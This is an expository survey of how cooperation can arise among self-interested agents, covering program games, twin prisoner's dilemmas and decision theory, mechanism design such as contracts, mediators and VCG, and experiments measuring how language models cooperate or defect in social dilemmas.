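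Reading source code makes mutual defection easier to escape. A player who tries grim trigger against a constant defector loses a point in the first round, but one who replaces DefectBot with FairBot loses nothing, because FairBot also defects against DefectBot. Once one player has switched, the other can raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by switching too. But neither has a positive reason to switch first, and we can't conclude from theory alone that either will.

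All of these results assume that the program a player shows is the one that runs. If Row could show FairBot and run DefectBot, Column would have no reason to trust what it reads. Program games therefore rely on commitment as well as transparency. Such commitment is realistic for some smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreements automatically, but less so for two companies that send each other files.

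### Playing against a copy

People can't read each other's source code, but they may be able to predict each other. In the 1960s, Anatol Rapoport argued that two rational players who know each other to be rational should cooperate even in a single round. In J. V. Howard's explanation, which Barasz and colleagues quote, two rational players in the same position should make the same choice, just as two good students working on the same sum get the same answer. Each player can therefore expect a payoff of 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality".

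The clearest case is the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, in which a player faces an exact copy of itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes it with the running example's payoffs. The question is whether an AI agent that cares only about its own payoff should cooperate in a single round when it has conclusive proof that its opponent runs the same decision-making algorithm.

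The match doesn't have to be perfect for the question to arise. Suppose that, whichever move Row makes, Column makes the same one with probability p. Row's expected payoffs, given each move, are:

- Cooperate: 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p
- Defect: 1p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 2p is greater than 3 − 2p, which means when p is above 3/4. At p = 0.9, cooperating gives 1.8 and defecting gives 1.2. At p = 0.6, cooperating gives 1.2 and defecting gives 1.8.

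It is easy to overestimate p. Two people who each cooperate 5% of the time, independently of each other, make the same move in more than 90% of games, simply because they nearly always defect. That doesn't help Row, because Column is no more likely to cooperate when Row does. What matters is the difference between the chance that Column cooperates if Row cooperates and the chance that Column cooperates if Row defects. In the running game, this difference has to exceed 1/2. (When p is 3/4, the two chances are 3/4 and 1/4.)

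The same threshold applied to the naive learner in opponent shaping, but the learner's move caused its partner's response. Row's move is only evidence of what Column does and has no effect on it.

### Should evidence count?

Philosophers disagree about whether Row should act on such evidence. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the action with the highest expected payoff given that one takes it. By this standard, Row should cooperate when p is above 3/4. In *causal decision theory*, only an action's effects matter. Row's move doesn't affect Column's, so Row should assign the same probability r to Column cooperating, whichever move Row makes. Cooperating is then worth 2r and defecting 1 + 2r, so Row should always defect, even against an exact copy.

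The causal theorist's best argument is that Column's choice doesn't depend on Row's. Imagine that Column has already moved and a friend of Row's has seen the move. Whichever move it was, the friend hopes that Row defects, because Row then gets 1 more than by cooperating. Row knows that the friend would advise defecting either way, so it seems odd for Row to cooperate.

Other cases suggest that good news is a poor guide to action. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a certain gene causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Learning that you don't smoke would be good news about your genes, but giving up cigarettes wouldn't change them. Evidential theorists often reply that someone who already feels the craving learns nothing more about their genes from smoking. This reply doesn't help the causal theorist with the twin case, since Row may have no evidence of what its copy will do until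 it has finished deciding.

The evidential theorist's best argument is that two evidential twins get 2 each, while two causal twins get 1 each. With an exact copy, the outcomes in which only one player defects can't happen, so the friend's advice depends on comparing possible outcomes with impossible ones. The causal theorist can answer that evidential reasoners do well because they have cooperative opponents, and that any of them would have got 3 by defecting against the same opponent. But on the evidential theorist's understanding of "if", Row's copy would have defected too if Row had. The two sides agree about the payoffs but disagree about what to hold fixed when Row imagines choosing differently.

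Meulemans and colleagues favor evidential decision theory for agents that are part of the world they predict. They accept that causal reasoning is right for an agent that acts on a system from outside. But an agent's deliberation is also an event in the world, and they argue that ignoring the evidence it provides about similar agents leads to worse predictions. This is a good argument for using Row's deliberation to predict Column, but it is less decisive about what Row should do, because a causal theorist can accept the prediction and still say that Row's choice doesn't affect Column.

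A third view, functional decision theory, holds that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Under this view, too, an agent should cooperate with a copy of itself. But the theory depends on working out what would have happened if a fixed algorithm had given a different output, and Meulemans and colleagues object that nobody has yet made this mathematically precise.

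An evidential agent that cooperates with its copy has no prosocial term in its objective. If we cut Column's payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 0, Row still values that outcome at 2. Row may stop cooperating, but only because Column is now in a different position, so Row can no longer expect it to make the same choice. The cooperation comes from the players' similarity and how they make decisions. A designer can choose the decision method with cooperation in mind. Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for building evidential agents: they open new routes to cooperation, and they are closer to current AI models, which predict what comes next from what has come before.

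### Agents that predict themselves

In the twin case, the agent starts with conclusive proof that its opponent is a copy. Meulemans and colleagues ask how an agent could discover this for itself. An ordinary Bayesian agent updates the probabilities of hypotheses about its environment as it makes observations. Their *embedded Bayesian agent* has hypotheses about whole "universes" that include the agent itself. It therefore predicts its own actions as well as everyone else's, and treats each action it takes as evidence about which universe it is in.

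They illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents that don't know they are identical. The discount factor is 0, so the agents care only about the current round and threats have no effect. Each agent starts with a probability α that its opponent is an exact copy, and a probability 1 − α that the opponent's strategy is an independent draw from a long list.

The agents make the same move in every round, because they are identical, and at first they both defect unless α is above 1/2. But every matching move is evidence that they are copies. Let m be the probability that a strategy drawn from the list would have defected in every round so far. If the opponent is a copy, only one draw has to fit the history, which has probability m. If the strategies are independent, two draws have to fit it, which has probability m². The probability that the opponent is a copy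 is therefore

α / (α + (1 − α)m)

This probability is also how much more likely the opponent is to cooperate if the agent does, so the agents start cooperating once it passes 1/2. Suppose α is 0.1 and a strategy from the list has an even chance of defecting in each of the first few rounds. The probability is 0.47 after three rounds of mutual defection and 0.64 after four, so both agents cooperate from the fifth round onwards.

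They may also defect forever. If a fifth of the list, by probability, consists of strategies that always answer defection with defection, m never falls below 0.2. Starting from an α of 0.1, the probability of a copy then never rises above 0.36. Whether these agents cooperate therefore depends on their initial beliefs, which somebody has to choose. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high α without appealing to the value of cooperation. They argue that simpler hypotheses deserve more weight, and that a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity.

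### What the theorems show

The main theorems rely on the *grain-of-truth* condition, which requires an agent to give the actual universe positive probability from the start. If it does, its predictions eventually become accurate. The condition is hard to meet when agents predict each other. Row's best strategy depends on its beliefs about Column, and Column's hypotheses must include that strategy. But adding it changes Column's beliefs, and perhaps Column's own strategy, which Row's hypotheses must then include, and so on.

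Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent solution exists. Their agents can consult an idealized predictor, or *oracle*, whose answers account for other agents consulting it too. The agents' hypotheses then include every universe a computer could simulate and universes containing agents that consult the oracle.

They also define two kinds of equilibrium that such agents can reach. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what its actions reveal about others, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. An *embedded equilibrium* also requires the agents to agree on what would happen if one of them acted differently. Mutual cooperation between twins satisfies both definitions, although it is never a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. Mutual defection can satisfy them too, because every Nash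 equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium if the agents agree that one player's deviation would not change the others' strategies.

In infinitely repeated games where every player sees every move, embedded agents that meet the grain-of-truth condition get arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. If they also start with the same beliefs, their behaviour approaches an embedded equilibrium.

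The theory predicts much less when agents can't see everything or don't know what rewards to expect. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of strategies without random choices can be a subjective embedded equilibrium in this setting, given suitable beliefs. For example, an agent might believe that changing its behaviour would lead to disaster, and so never find out that it is wrong. Even an ordinary agent can come to cooperate with its twin if it falsely believes that its moves cause its environment to copy them. Q-learners that cooperate because they have explored too little are somewhat similar.

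These theorems describe ideal agents that no computer could run. The agents must also all consult the same oracle, so they already partly agree before they meet. Real systems would have to approximate these agents, and Meulemans and colleagues expect that any practical approximation would probably violate the grain-of-truth condition. They don't know how much of the benefit would survive. Weis and colleagues trained some agents to predict their own moves, but they attribute the resulting cooperation to mutual extortion, not to similarity.

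## Can the rules of a game turn self-interest into cooperation?

Most players can't read each other's source code, and few face an exact copy of themselves. Someone who controls the rules may still get them to cooperate by changing the payoff of each move. Game theory usually takes a game as given and works out what self-interested players will do. *Mechanism design* starts with the behaviour a designer wants and looks for rules that will lead self-interested players to produce it. A *mechanism* is a set of rules, payments or intermediaries that the designer adds to a game for this purpose.

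The economist Leonid Hurwicz laid the foundations of mechanism design between 1960 and 1973, in work that grew out of a debate about the efficiency of different economic systems. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) describes a Soviet counterpart that V. N. Burkov began in 1969, about how a governing body should plan and reward its subordinates' work. The two schools didn't cite each other at first, but they studied the same problem, in which a designer picks the rules, the players pick their strategies, and the designer judges the rules by the outcome.

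### A contract

Suppose Row and Column sign a contract under which a defector pays the other player 2. If both defect, the payments cancel. The running game becomes:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Row defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Row now gets 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, whatever Column does, so cooperation dominates. Any payment above 1 would be enough. The players pay each other, so the total in each cell is unchanged.

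Both players have a reason to sign, because each gets 2 with the contract and 1 without it. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) uses the same example with 3 subtracted from every payoff and a payment of 1.5. It contrasts contracts with gifts, which agents can make freely as they play. Gifts don't change the equilibria of a game, because an agent never gains by giving its own reward away, so the promise has to be binding before the players move.

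Christoffersen and colleagues also prove a general theorem about games in which one agent proposes a contract and each of the others can veto it. If every agent sees everything that happens and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every subgame perfect equilibrium maximizes the sum of the agents' payoffs.

But the proposer takes the whole gain. In the running game, Row can add a signing fee of 1 to the contract. Column then ends up with 1, the same as it would get by refusing, and Row gets 3. Letting several agents make proposals doesn't solve this, because the theorem no longer holds and the total payoff may fall.

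Column is indifferent about signing such a contract, so expecting it to sign assumes a little goodwill. Burkov's school calls this assumption the "benevolence hypothesis", under which an agent with several actions that are equally good for itself picks the one that is best for the designer. The assumption is harmless here because Row could charge 0.99 and give Column a selfish reason to sign. Novikov notes that arbitrarily small bonuses have the same effect in the school's models of incentives.

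In experiments with two, four and eight learning agents, contracts led to full cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Selfish agents without contracts got stuck at poor equilibria, as did agents that could only make gifts. Contracts also helped in Clean Up, the game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. In larger versions, the agents first had to practise under randomly chosen contracts, because otherwise they settled on bad contracts before learning how to respond to good ones.

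However, Christoffersen and colleagues wrote the form of each contract by hand. In Clean Up, it was a payment for each piece of waste removed, and the agents chose only the amount. The agents learned that cleaning was worth paying for, but the researchers had already identified it as the behavior to reward.

### A mediator

If the players can't pay each other, they can use a *mediator*, a trusted third party that moves for anyone who delegates to it. Everybody knows its plan in advance. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone:

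| | Column delegates | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row delegates** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Row cooperates** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating is never worse for Row than defecting, and is better if Column delegates too. The mediator serves much the same purpose as FairBot, which cooperates only with a program that provably cooperates with it, but neither player has to read any code.

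Two players who both defect directly are still in equilibrium, since a player who delegates alone gets 1 either way. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, prove that mediators and contracts can sustain any outcome that all the players prefer to some Nash equilibrium of the original game. In their set-up, where the players propose and vote on the mechanism themselves, it is also an equilibrium for everybody to reject the contract and defect. (They go on to test both mechanisms on language models.)

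Mediators are harder to design for three players. In one of the games that Tewolde and colleagues use, each player has 1 unit to keep or put into a pot, which grows by half and is then shared equally. If all three contribute, each gets 1.5, and if nobody does, each keeps 1. A mediator that contributes whenever at least two players delegate gives the third a reason to stay out, because it then gets 2 while the others get 1. A mediator that contributes only when all three delegate removes this incentive, but then one player who refuses to delegate can stop it from contributing for anyone.

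*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same problem with learning agents. Two of three agents committed to a naive mediator, and the third exploited them. When only two agents committed to a better mediator, it sometimes cooperated, but rarely enough that the third gained nothing by not committing.

### When the designer doesn't know what people want

A contract for the running game is easy to write because everyone knows the payoffs. In other games, the designer often has to ask people for their payoffs, and they may lie. Suppose three people are choosing between two projects, X and Y. Measured in money, A values X at 5, B values Y at 4 and C values Y at 2, and each values the other project at nothing. The designer wants the project with the higher total value, which is Y, by 6 to 5. If the designer adds up what people report, A has a reason to report 100 for X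 and B has a reason to report 1,000 for Y.

The *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule*, or VCG, which William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed between 1961 and 1973, solves this with payments. It picks the project with the highest reported total, then charges each person for the loss that their presence causes the others:

payment = (the best total the others could get without this person) − (the others' total from the chosen project)

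| | Others' best total without this person | Others' total from Y | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 6 (from Y) | 6 | 0 |
| **B** | 5 (from X) | 2 | 3 |
| **C** | 5 (from X) | 4 | 1 |

B can't gain by lying. Given the other two reports, Y wins if B reports more than 3, and B then pays exactly 3 however much more it reports. Y is worth 4 to B, so B gains 1 by reporting truthfully. Reporting 10 would give the same result, while reporting 2 would make X win and B would lose that gain. A could make X win by reporting more than 6, but would then pay 6 for something worth 5 to it.

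The general argument takes one line of algebra. A person's value minus their payment equals

(own value of the chosen project) + (others' reported total from it) − (others' best total without this person)

A person's report cannot affect the last term. The rule chooses the project that maximizes the sum of the first two terms, with the person's *reported* value in place of the true one. If the person reports truthfully, the rule therefore maximizes exactly what they care about, whatever the others report.

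The guarantee only holds for people who act alone. If B and C both report 6, Y still wins, but neither report alone changes the result any more, so B and C pay nothing. Like the sellers who keep prices high, B and C gain by cooperating with each other, this time against the rule.

### Why the money can't simply go back

The rule collects 4 in the example. Its purpose is to choose a project, not to raise money, but returning the 4 to the participants can reward exaggeration. Suppose the designer gives it to A, who paid nothing and didn't get X. If A reports 5.9 instead of 5, Y still wins, but B's payment rises to 3.9 and C's to 1.9, so A receives 5.8 instead of 4. Splitting the money equally also rewards A for exaggerating, since A's share rises from 1.33 to 1.93.

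Refunds are safe only if nobody can influence their own refund. The designer could give each person a third of what the rule would have collected without them, which is 0 for A, 2/3 for B and 4/3 for C. This returns half of the 4 collected without changing anyone's incentives. But if B had wanted X instead of Y, the rule would have collected nothing, and the same formula would have required refunds totaling 4/3.

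Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that this problem has no general solution. As *Almost Budget Balanced Mechanisms with Scalar Bids For Allocation of a Divisible Good* (2016) states their theorem, if people's possible values are varied enough, no rule based on money payments can do all of the following:

- make truth-telling the best choice whatever others report
- always choose the option with the highest total value
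- collect exactly as much as it pays out

The loss can be small in practice. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) notes that some auction rules can return a large share of the money they collect when there are many participants, although returning all of it means sometimes giving up the best allocation.

Trade between two people has the opposite problem, a shortage of money. Suppose a seller would sell a painting for 4 or more and a buyer would pay up to 6. To make both report truthfully, VCG charges the buyer the seller's figure, 4, and pays the seller the buyer's figure, 6, so somebody else has to supply the missing 2.

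Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that no rule can secure every worthwhile trade without outside money if both sides are free to walk away, their values are private, and it isn't certain in advance whether a trade is worthwhile. This holds even if truth-telling only has to be each side's best choice on average, given what it expects of the other. A fixed price of 5 needs no subsidy and gives nobody a reason to lie, but it prevents a trade between a seller who would accept 2 and a buyer who would pay 4. *Socially efficient mechanism on the minimum budget* (2024) instead calculates the smallest subsidy a VCG rule needs to ensure that nobody loses by taking part.

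### Promises that need no consent

Jackson and Wilkie (2000) show in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* that, even with full information and free, enforceable contracts, whether selfish players can resolve a dilemma by themselves depends on how they make their contracts. In their model, each player announces binding promises to pay the other for particular moves before they play the game. The promises take effect without the other player's agreement.

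In one prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets −1. If each promises to pay the other 2 for cooperating, neither gains by defecting. But Row can do better by instead promising Column slightly more than 1 for every act of cooperation, including Row's own. Row then prefers to defect and Column prefers to cooperate, which leaves Row with almost 3 and Column with almost nothing.

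Even without a promise from Column, Row can get almost 3 by paying Column slightly more than 1 to cooperate and then defecting. Column can do the same to Row. Their combined payoff is never more than 4, so they can't both get 3, and no pair of promises that leads to mutual cooperation is stable.

In the running game, the same trick gives Row slightly less than 3 − 1 = 2, which is no better than mutual cooperation. Jackson and Wilkie's theorem therefore implies that one-sided promises can support cooperation here. It is enough for each player to promise the other 1 if it alone defects. Jackson and Wilkie's paper rules out cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only for some payoffs, although Tewolde and colleagues cite it as ruling out cooperation in that game.

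Cooperation is easier to secure with a third person, even one with no stake in the game. If Row promises to pay a large sum to each of two people if it defects, neither can cancel the penalty by paying Row back, since that person would receive one sum but have to refund two. The third person acts like an escrow agent holding a deposit. Alternatively, both parties can sign a contract that forbids any further contracts between them.

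### Paying agents for what they add

A designer who trains a team of learning agents can set their rewards directly. The simplest case for learning is a *potential game*, in which there is a single function Φ of everybody's moves that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes its move. If players switch only when they gain, Φ rises with every switch. In a finite game it can't rise forever, so the players must stop at a Nash equilibrium.

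The equilibrium need not be good for the players. The running example is a potential game because switching to defection always raises a player's payoff by 1. The potential Φ is 0 when both cooperate, 1 when one defects and 2 when both do, so players who each improve their own payoff end up at mutual defection. Under the contract, switching to cooperation raises a player's payoff instead, so Φ is highest at mutual cooperation.

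*Difference rewards* let the designer choose Φ. Let G be a score for the whole group. Each agent's reward is

G(what everybody did) − G(the same, with this agent's move replaced by a default)

so an agent receives what its own move added. In the running game, let G be the total payoff and the default be defection. G is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating therefore earns an agent 1 and defecting earns it 0, whatever the other does. As Garrido-Merchán proves, the agent can't affect the second term, so a change of move alters its reward by exactly as much as it alters G. The game is then a potential game with G as its potential.

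VCG uses the same idea. The total value is 6 with B and at most 5 without B, and B's gain after paying equals the difference, 1.

Agents with difference rewards can still settle on a poor result when no single agent can improve on it. In Escape Room, three of five agents must each lose 1 point to pull a lever before the others can gain 10 each. If each agent chooses once between the lever and the door, with the door as the default, an agent that pulls the lever alone has a difference reward of −1. Nobody pulling is therefore an equilibrium, even though the third agent to pull would get a difference reward of 19.

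An outsider can sometimes solve this sort of problem for free. Suppose two players get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. If the outsider promises 2 to anyone who chooses A alone, A becomes the better choice whatever the other player does. Both then choose A, so the outsider pays nothing. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) describes a theorem by Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz that extends this to any equilibrium without random moves. Mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium in the running example, so there the outsider would have to pay the players when they cooperated.

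Difference rewards can also add up to more than the group produced. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, three agents produce 14 together, the first two produce 11 without the third, and the third produces 8 with either of the others. The difference rewards are 6, 6 and 3, which sum to 15. The excess doesn't matter for a training signal, but a firm couldn't pay these amounts as wages. The *Shapley value*, which averages what each agent adds over all the orders in which they could join, gives 5.67, 5.67 and 2.67. These sum to 14, but calculating them requires the output of every possible subgroup, and the number of subgroups doubles with each extra agent.

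### Whose value is it?

Row can cooperate under the contract without caring about Column. Row's payment depends on the moves, not on Column's payoffs. If we cut Column's payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 0, all of Row's payoffs stay the same, so by this test Row's objective has no prosocial term. Neither does B's under VCG. A change in what A wants may change the price B faces, but B still cares only about its own project and money.

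Difference rewards are a less clear case. If a firm pays them as wages to self-interested workers, the workers pass the test because they care only about the wage. But a learning agent's reward is its objective, so a designer who uses difference rewards writes the group's score into the agent. As a learning agent, Row fails the test because the same cut to Column's payoff lowers Row's difference reward for cooperating with a cooperator from 1 to −1.

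Even when the players' objectives don't include cooperation as a value, the designer has chosen what the rules should achieve. Novikov describes the designer's task as maximizing "its own criterion", which may be social welfare or revenue. For example, suppose two bidders in an auction have values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, the item always goes to whoever values it most, and the seller earns 1/3 on average. A seller who cares only about revenue would set a minimum price of 1/2, which raises the average to 5/12 but leaves the item unsold a quarter of the time. The bidders are equally selfish and truthful in both auctions, so the difference comes entirely from the seller's objective.

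Garrido-Merchán gives the example of two roads. One always takes an hour, and the other takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. Selfish drivers all choose the second road, since it is never slower, and everybody spends an hour. If half used each road, the average would be 45 minutes. A toll on the second road, equal to the delay each driver causes the others, produces this split. A designer who maximizes total gains also has to decide whose gains to count and in what units.

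But no driver is better off, because those on the second road spend half an hour driving and pay a toll worth another half hour to them, while those on the first road still take an hour. The whole gain goes to whoever collects the toll, and drivers benefit only if they get some of it back. The calculation also assumes that an hour is worth the same amount of money to everyone. In reality, a toll tends to push poorer drivers onto the slower road.

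VCG likewise treats money as a common measure. If A is poor, 5 may be a larger sacrifice for A than 4 and 2 are for B and C, but the rule adds only the amounts. Treating the total as a measure of welfare requires comparing one person's welfare with another's, and there is no basis for that comparison in the players' self-interest.

### Rules that players choose for themselves

The best reply is that Row and Column could write the contract themselves, since both would sign it for selfish reasons. On this view, self-interest produces both the rules and the cooperation, so no benevolent designer is necessary.

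The idea goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that people who harm one another can bargain their way to an efficient result. *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights* (Bar-Gill and Engel, 2016) lists the conditions of the Coase theorem: property rights are perfect, contracts are perfectly enforceable, bargaining is free of cost, and the parties are rational and know each other's preferences. Under these conditions, initial ownership affects how the parties share the gains, but not whether they reach an efficient result. The first condition may matter less than the others, since property rights had only a limited effect on efficiency in Bar-Gill and Engel's experiment.

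The other conditions are hard to meet. If the parties don't know each other's preferences, they face the problem that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified. If payoffs aren't money or something like it, there may be nothing to transfer. And if a person can stay out and still benefit from the others' agreement, as in the game with the shared pot, everyone may wait for someone else to sign.

Self-interested parties also have no reason to protect people outside the agreement. Jackson and Wilkie consider two firms in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. If each firm promises to pay its rival half of the monopoly profit if it undercuts that rival, both can charge the monopoly price, even in a single round. Both firms agree willingly, but their customers pay more. Self-interest can therefore explain rules that benefit the people who adopt them, but a rule that protects anyone else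 needs another explanation.

Contracts also need an enforcer. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe an alternative called *disarmament*, in which players take turns giving up options in ways the other can verify. In the running game, a player who gives up defection all at once gets 0, because the other then defects. But the players can disarm in small steps. Row first gives up every option in which it cooperates less than 19% of the time. Column goes next, and they keep alternating, with each step nine-tenths the size of the one before.

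A step of size s lowers the payoff of the player who takes it by s and raises the other player's by 2s. If each step is q times the size of the one before, continuing is better than stopping whenever 2q is greater than 1. Grim trigger has the same threshold of 1/2, but for the discount factor instead of q. With q at 0.9, Row ends up with close to 1.8 and Column with close to 2.1, compared with 1 each if they never start. For software, the steps could be lines of code that each side commits in turn. But if players can give up only whole moves, and not small probabilities of making them, disarmament doesn't always succeed, and determining whether it can is computationally hard in general.

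## Do language models cooperate when told to maximise their own score?

Language models can attempt any game described in words, so researchers can test the same models under different rules. Tewolde and colleagues did this with six models and four social dilemmas. They told each model that its objective was to maximise its own total points, then compared how it played with no mechanism and with repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts. The instruction contains no prosocial term. But we can't inspect a language model's real objective as we can a Q-learner's reward formula, so we have to judge from behaviour whether the models followed the instruction.

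### The same models under different rules

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash, which counted twice, once with reasoning and once without. They played in every combination, with neutral labels for the moves and no names for the games. Two of the games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the game with a shared pot that grows by half.

In the third game, the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that number. Otherwise both get the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. Both get 5 if they both name 5, but each can gain by going one lower than the other, and repeating this reasoning leads both to name 2. In the fourth, a trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.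 Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If the investor entrusts the money and the partner keeps it, the partner gets 20 and the investor gets nothing.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that the mechanisms could work in all of these games. Mediators and contracts can sustain any outcome that all the players prefer to a Nash equilibrium, and so can repetition and reputation if another round is likely enough. The proofs all adapt grim trigger so that players punish a deviation by returning to the original equilibrium, and the resulting cooperation is subgame perfect.

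Reputation is the trickiest case. Every player starts out "good" and turns "bad" if it fails to cooperate when all its partners are good. Players cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. To judge whether an old defection was justified, a player has to know whether the victim was bad at the time, which depends on how the victim had treated its earlier partners, how those partners had behaved before that, and so on. The proof therefore requires players to have the full record. Everyone defecting is also still an equilibrium under every mechanism, so the theorem can't predict what the models will do.

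In the experiments, repeated games had an 80% chance of another round, and models saw the last three rounds. This setting favours cooperation. In the running game, grim trigger beats constant defection at this δ if the partner has more than a one in four chance of also playing grim trigger. In the reputation games, partners changed every round. One version showed a model its partner's record, and a fuller version added the records of the partner's past partners. The models also wrote and voted on proposals for mediators and contracts.

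The table gives average payoffs across the four games, scaled so that 0 is universal defection and 1 is universal cooperation. The last column gives the unscaled average for the running game.

| Rules | Six models, equally common | After selection | Running game, before selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.10 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.77 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.32 | – | 1.41 |
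| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | – | 1.36 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.83 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.84 |

With no mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, but apparently not out of kindness. It sometimes identified the dominant move and then randomized anyway to "stay unpredictable".

Contracts did best partly because one good proposal was enough for all the players. In the running game, 81% of the contracts that models proposed made cooperation at least as good as defection, whatever the other player did. Mediators did slightly worse because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator that won the vote.

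Reputation worked poorly, even though the theorem covers a fuller version of it. The models punished partners who had just defected by defecting against them 80% to 100% of the time. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with newcomers who had no record, so a selfish player had little reason to earn a good reputation.

For the "after selection" column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the six models start out equally common and those with higher payoffs spread over 1,000 steps. (They couldn't do this for reputation, where partners keep changing.) Selection removed the few cooperators when there was no mechanism, and removed the defectors when there was one. This is encouraging if the worry is that competition will destroy cooperation. But the models didn't learn during these simulations, so the results show only that models which cooperate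 well with each other can get higher payoffs than the rest of this group of six, not that training for higher payoffs would produce such models.

### What reasons did the models give?

Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to sort the models' written reasoning into 15 kinds of justification. The most common justifications under every mechanism were maximizing one's own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy. Dislike of inequality and conformity to social norms almost never appeared. With no mechanism, only a few responses, all from Gemini, mentioned trust or group welfare.

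These are the reasons one would expect from self-interested players who see that cooperation raises their scores. But they are weak evidence by themselves, because the models had just read an instruction to maximize their own points and would naturally explain themselves in those terms. The models' defection when there was no mechanism is better evidence of self-interest, because a model with a strong habit of cooperating would have cooperated there too.

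### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Two studies from 2025 suggested that it does. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, ran a one-round prisoner's dilemma 100 times with each of eight models. The table shows how often they cooperated:

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96% | 3% |
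| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100% | 96% |

They also tested a single model, GPT-4o, and changed only how it reached its decision. It contributed to a shared pot 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% of the time when it first worked through 15 steps. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", so some of the drop may come from what the steps contained.

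The selfish models did well only at others' expense. In ten-round games with four players, o1 earned more than GPT-4o when they were in the same group, but groups of only o1 averaged 740 points, compared with 3,932 for groups of only GPT-4o.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) found the same tendency in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and in each round they could join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. A player counted as a free-rider if it contributed a quarter of its tokens or less. The free-riding rate was 69% for o1-mini and 51% for o1-preview, but zero for four models without special training in reasoning. One o1-mini player wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". For a third reasoning model, o3-mini, the rate was 7% at low reasoning effort, 0% at medium and 30% at high. The 51%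 and 30% figures each come from a single run.

Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V3 defected without it and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated with it. Tewolde and colleagues found in their 2026 experiments that Qwen3-30B and the version of Gemini without reasoning defected as readily as the reasoning models. They speculate that developers now train nearly all models on text produced by reasoning models. A simpler difference is that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left the goal out of their prompts, so their models had to supply one.

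### The same dilemma told as a story

Models that defect for points often cooperate when the same game is presented as a story. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 1,535 high-stakes situations, each with the structure of one of six simple games. In one situation, two defence ministers must each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or press ahead. Pairs of identical models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of all cases and in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas, where the rate ranged from 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus to 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. It was 75% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 59% for GPT-5.2, both of which had nearly always defected when Tewolde and colleagues told them to maximise points.

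When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium move, defection, about 91% of the time on average. The structure of the game was the same in both versions, so it can't account for the extra cooperation. The stories may have brought out values that the models had learned, or the models may have considered people whose interests aren't included in the payoffs, such as the civilians who would live with the weapons.

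Cobben and colleagues also tried several mechanisms on six of the models. A mediator worked best, raising the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points. This mediator only gives each player private advice, whereas some mediators can move on a player's behalf. Advice can help selfish players who only need to coordinate, as in some of the six games. But defection still dominates in a prisoner's dilemma whatever the mediator recommends, so any gain there came from the models' willingness to follow the advice.

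In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Contracts increased crashes from 6% to 38%, because models that expected the other driver to swerve often went straight.

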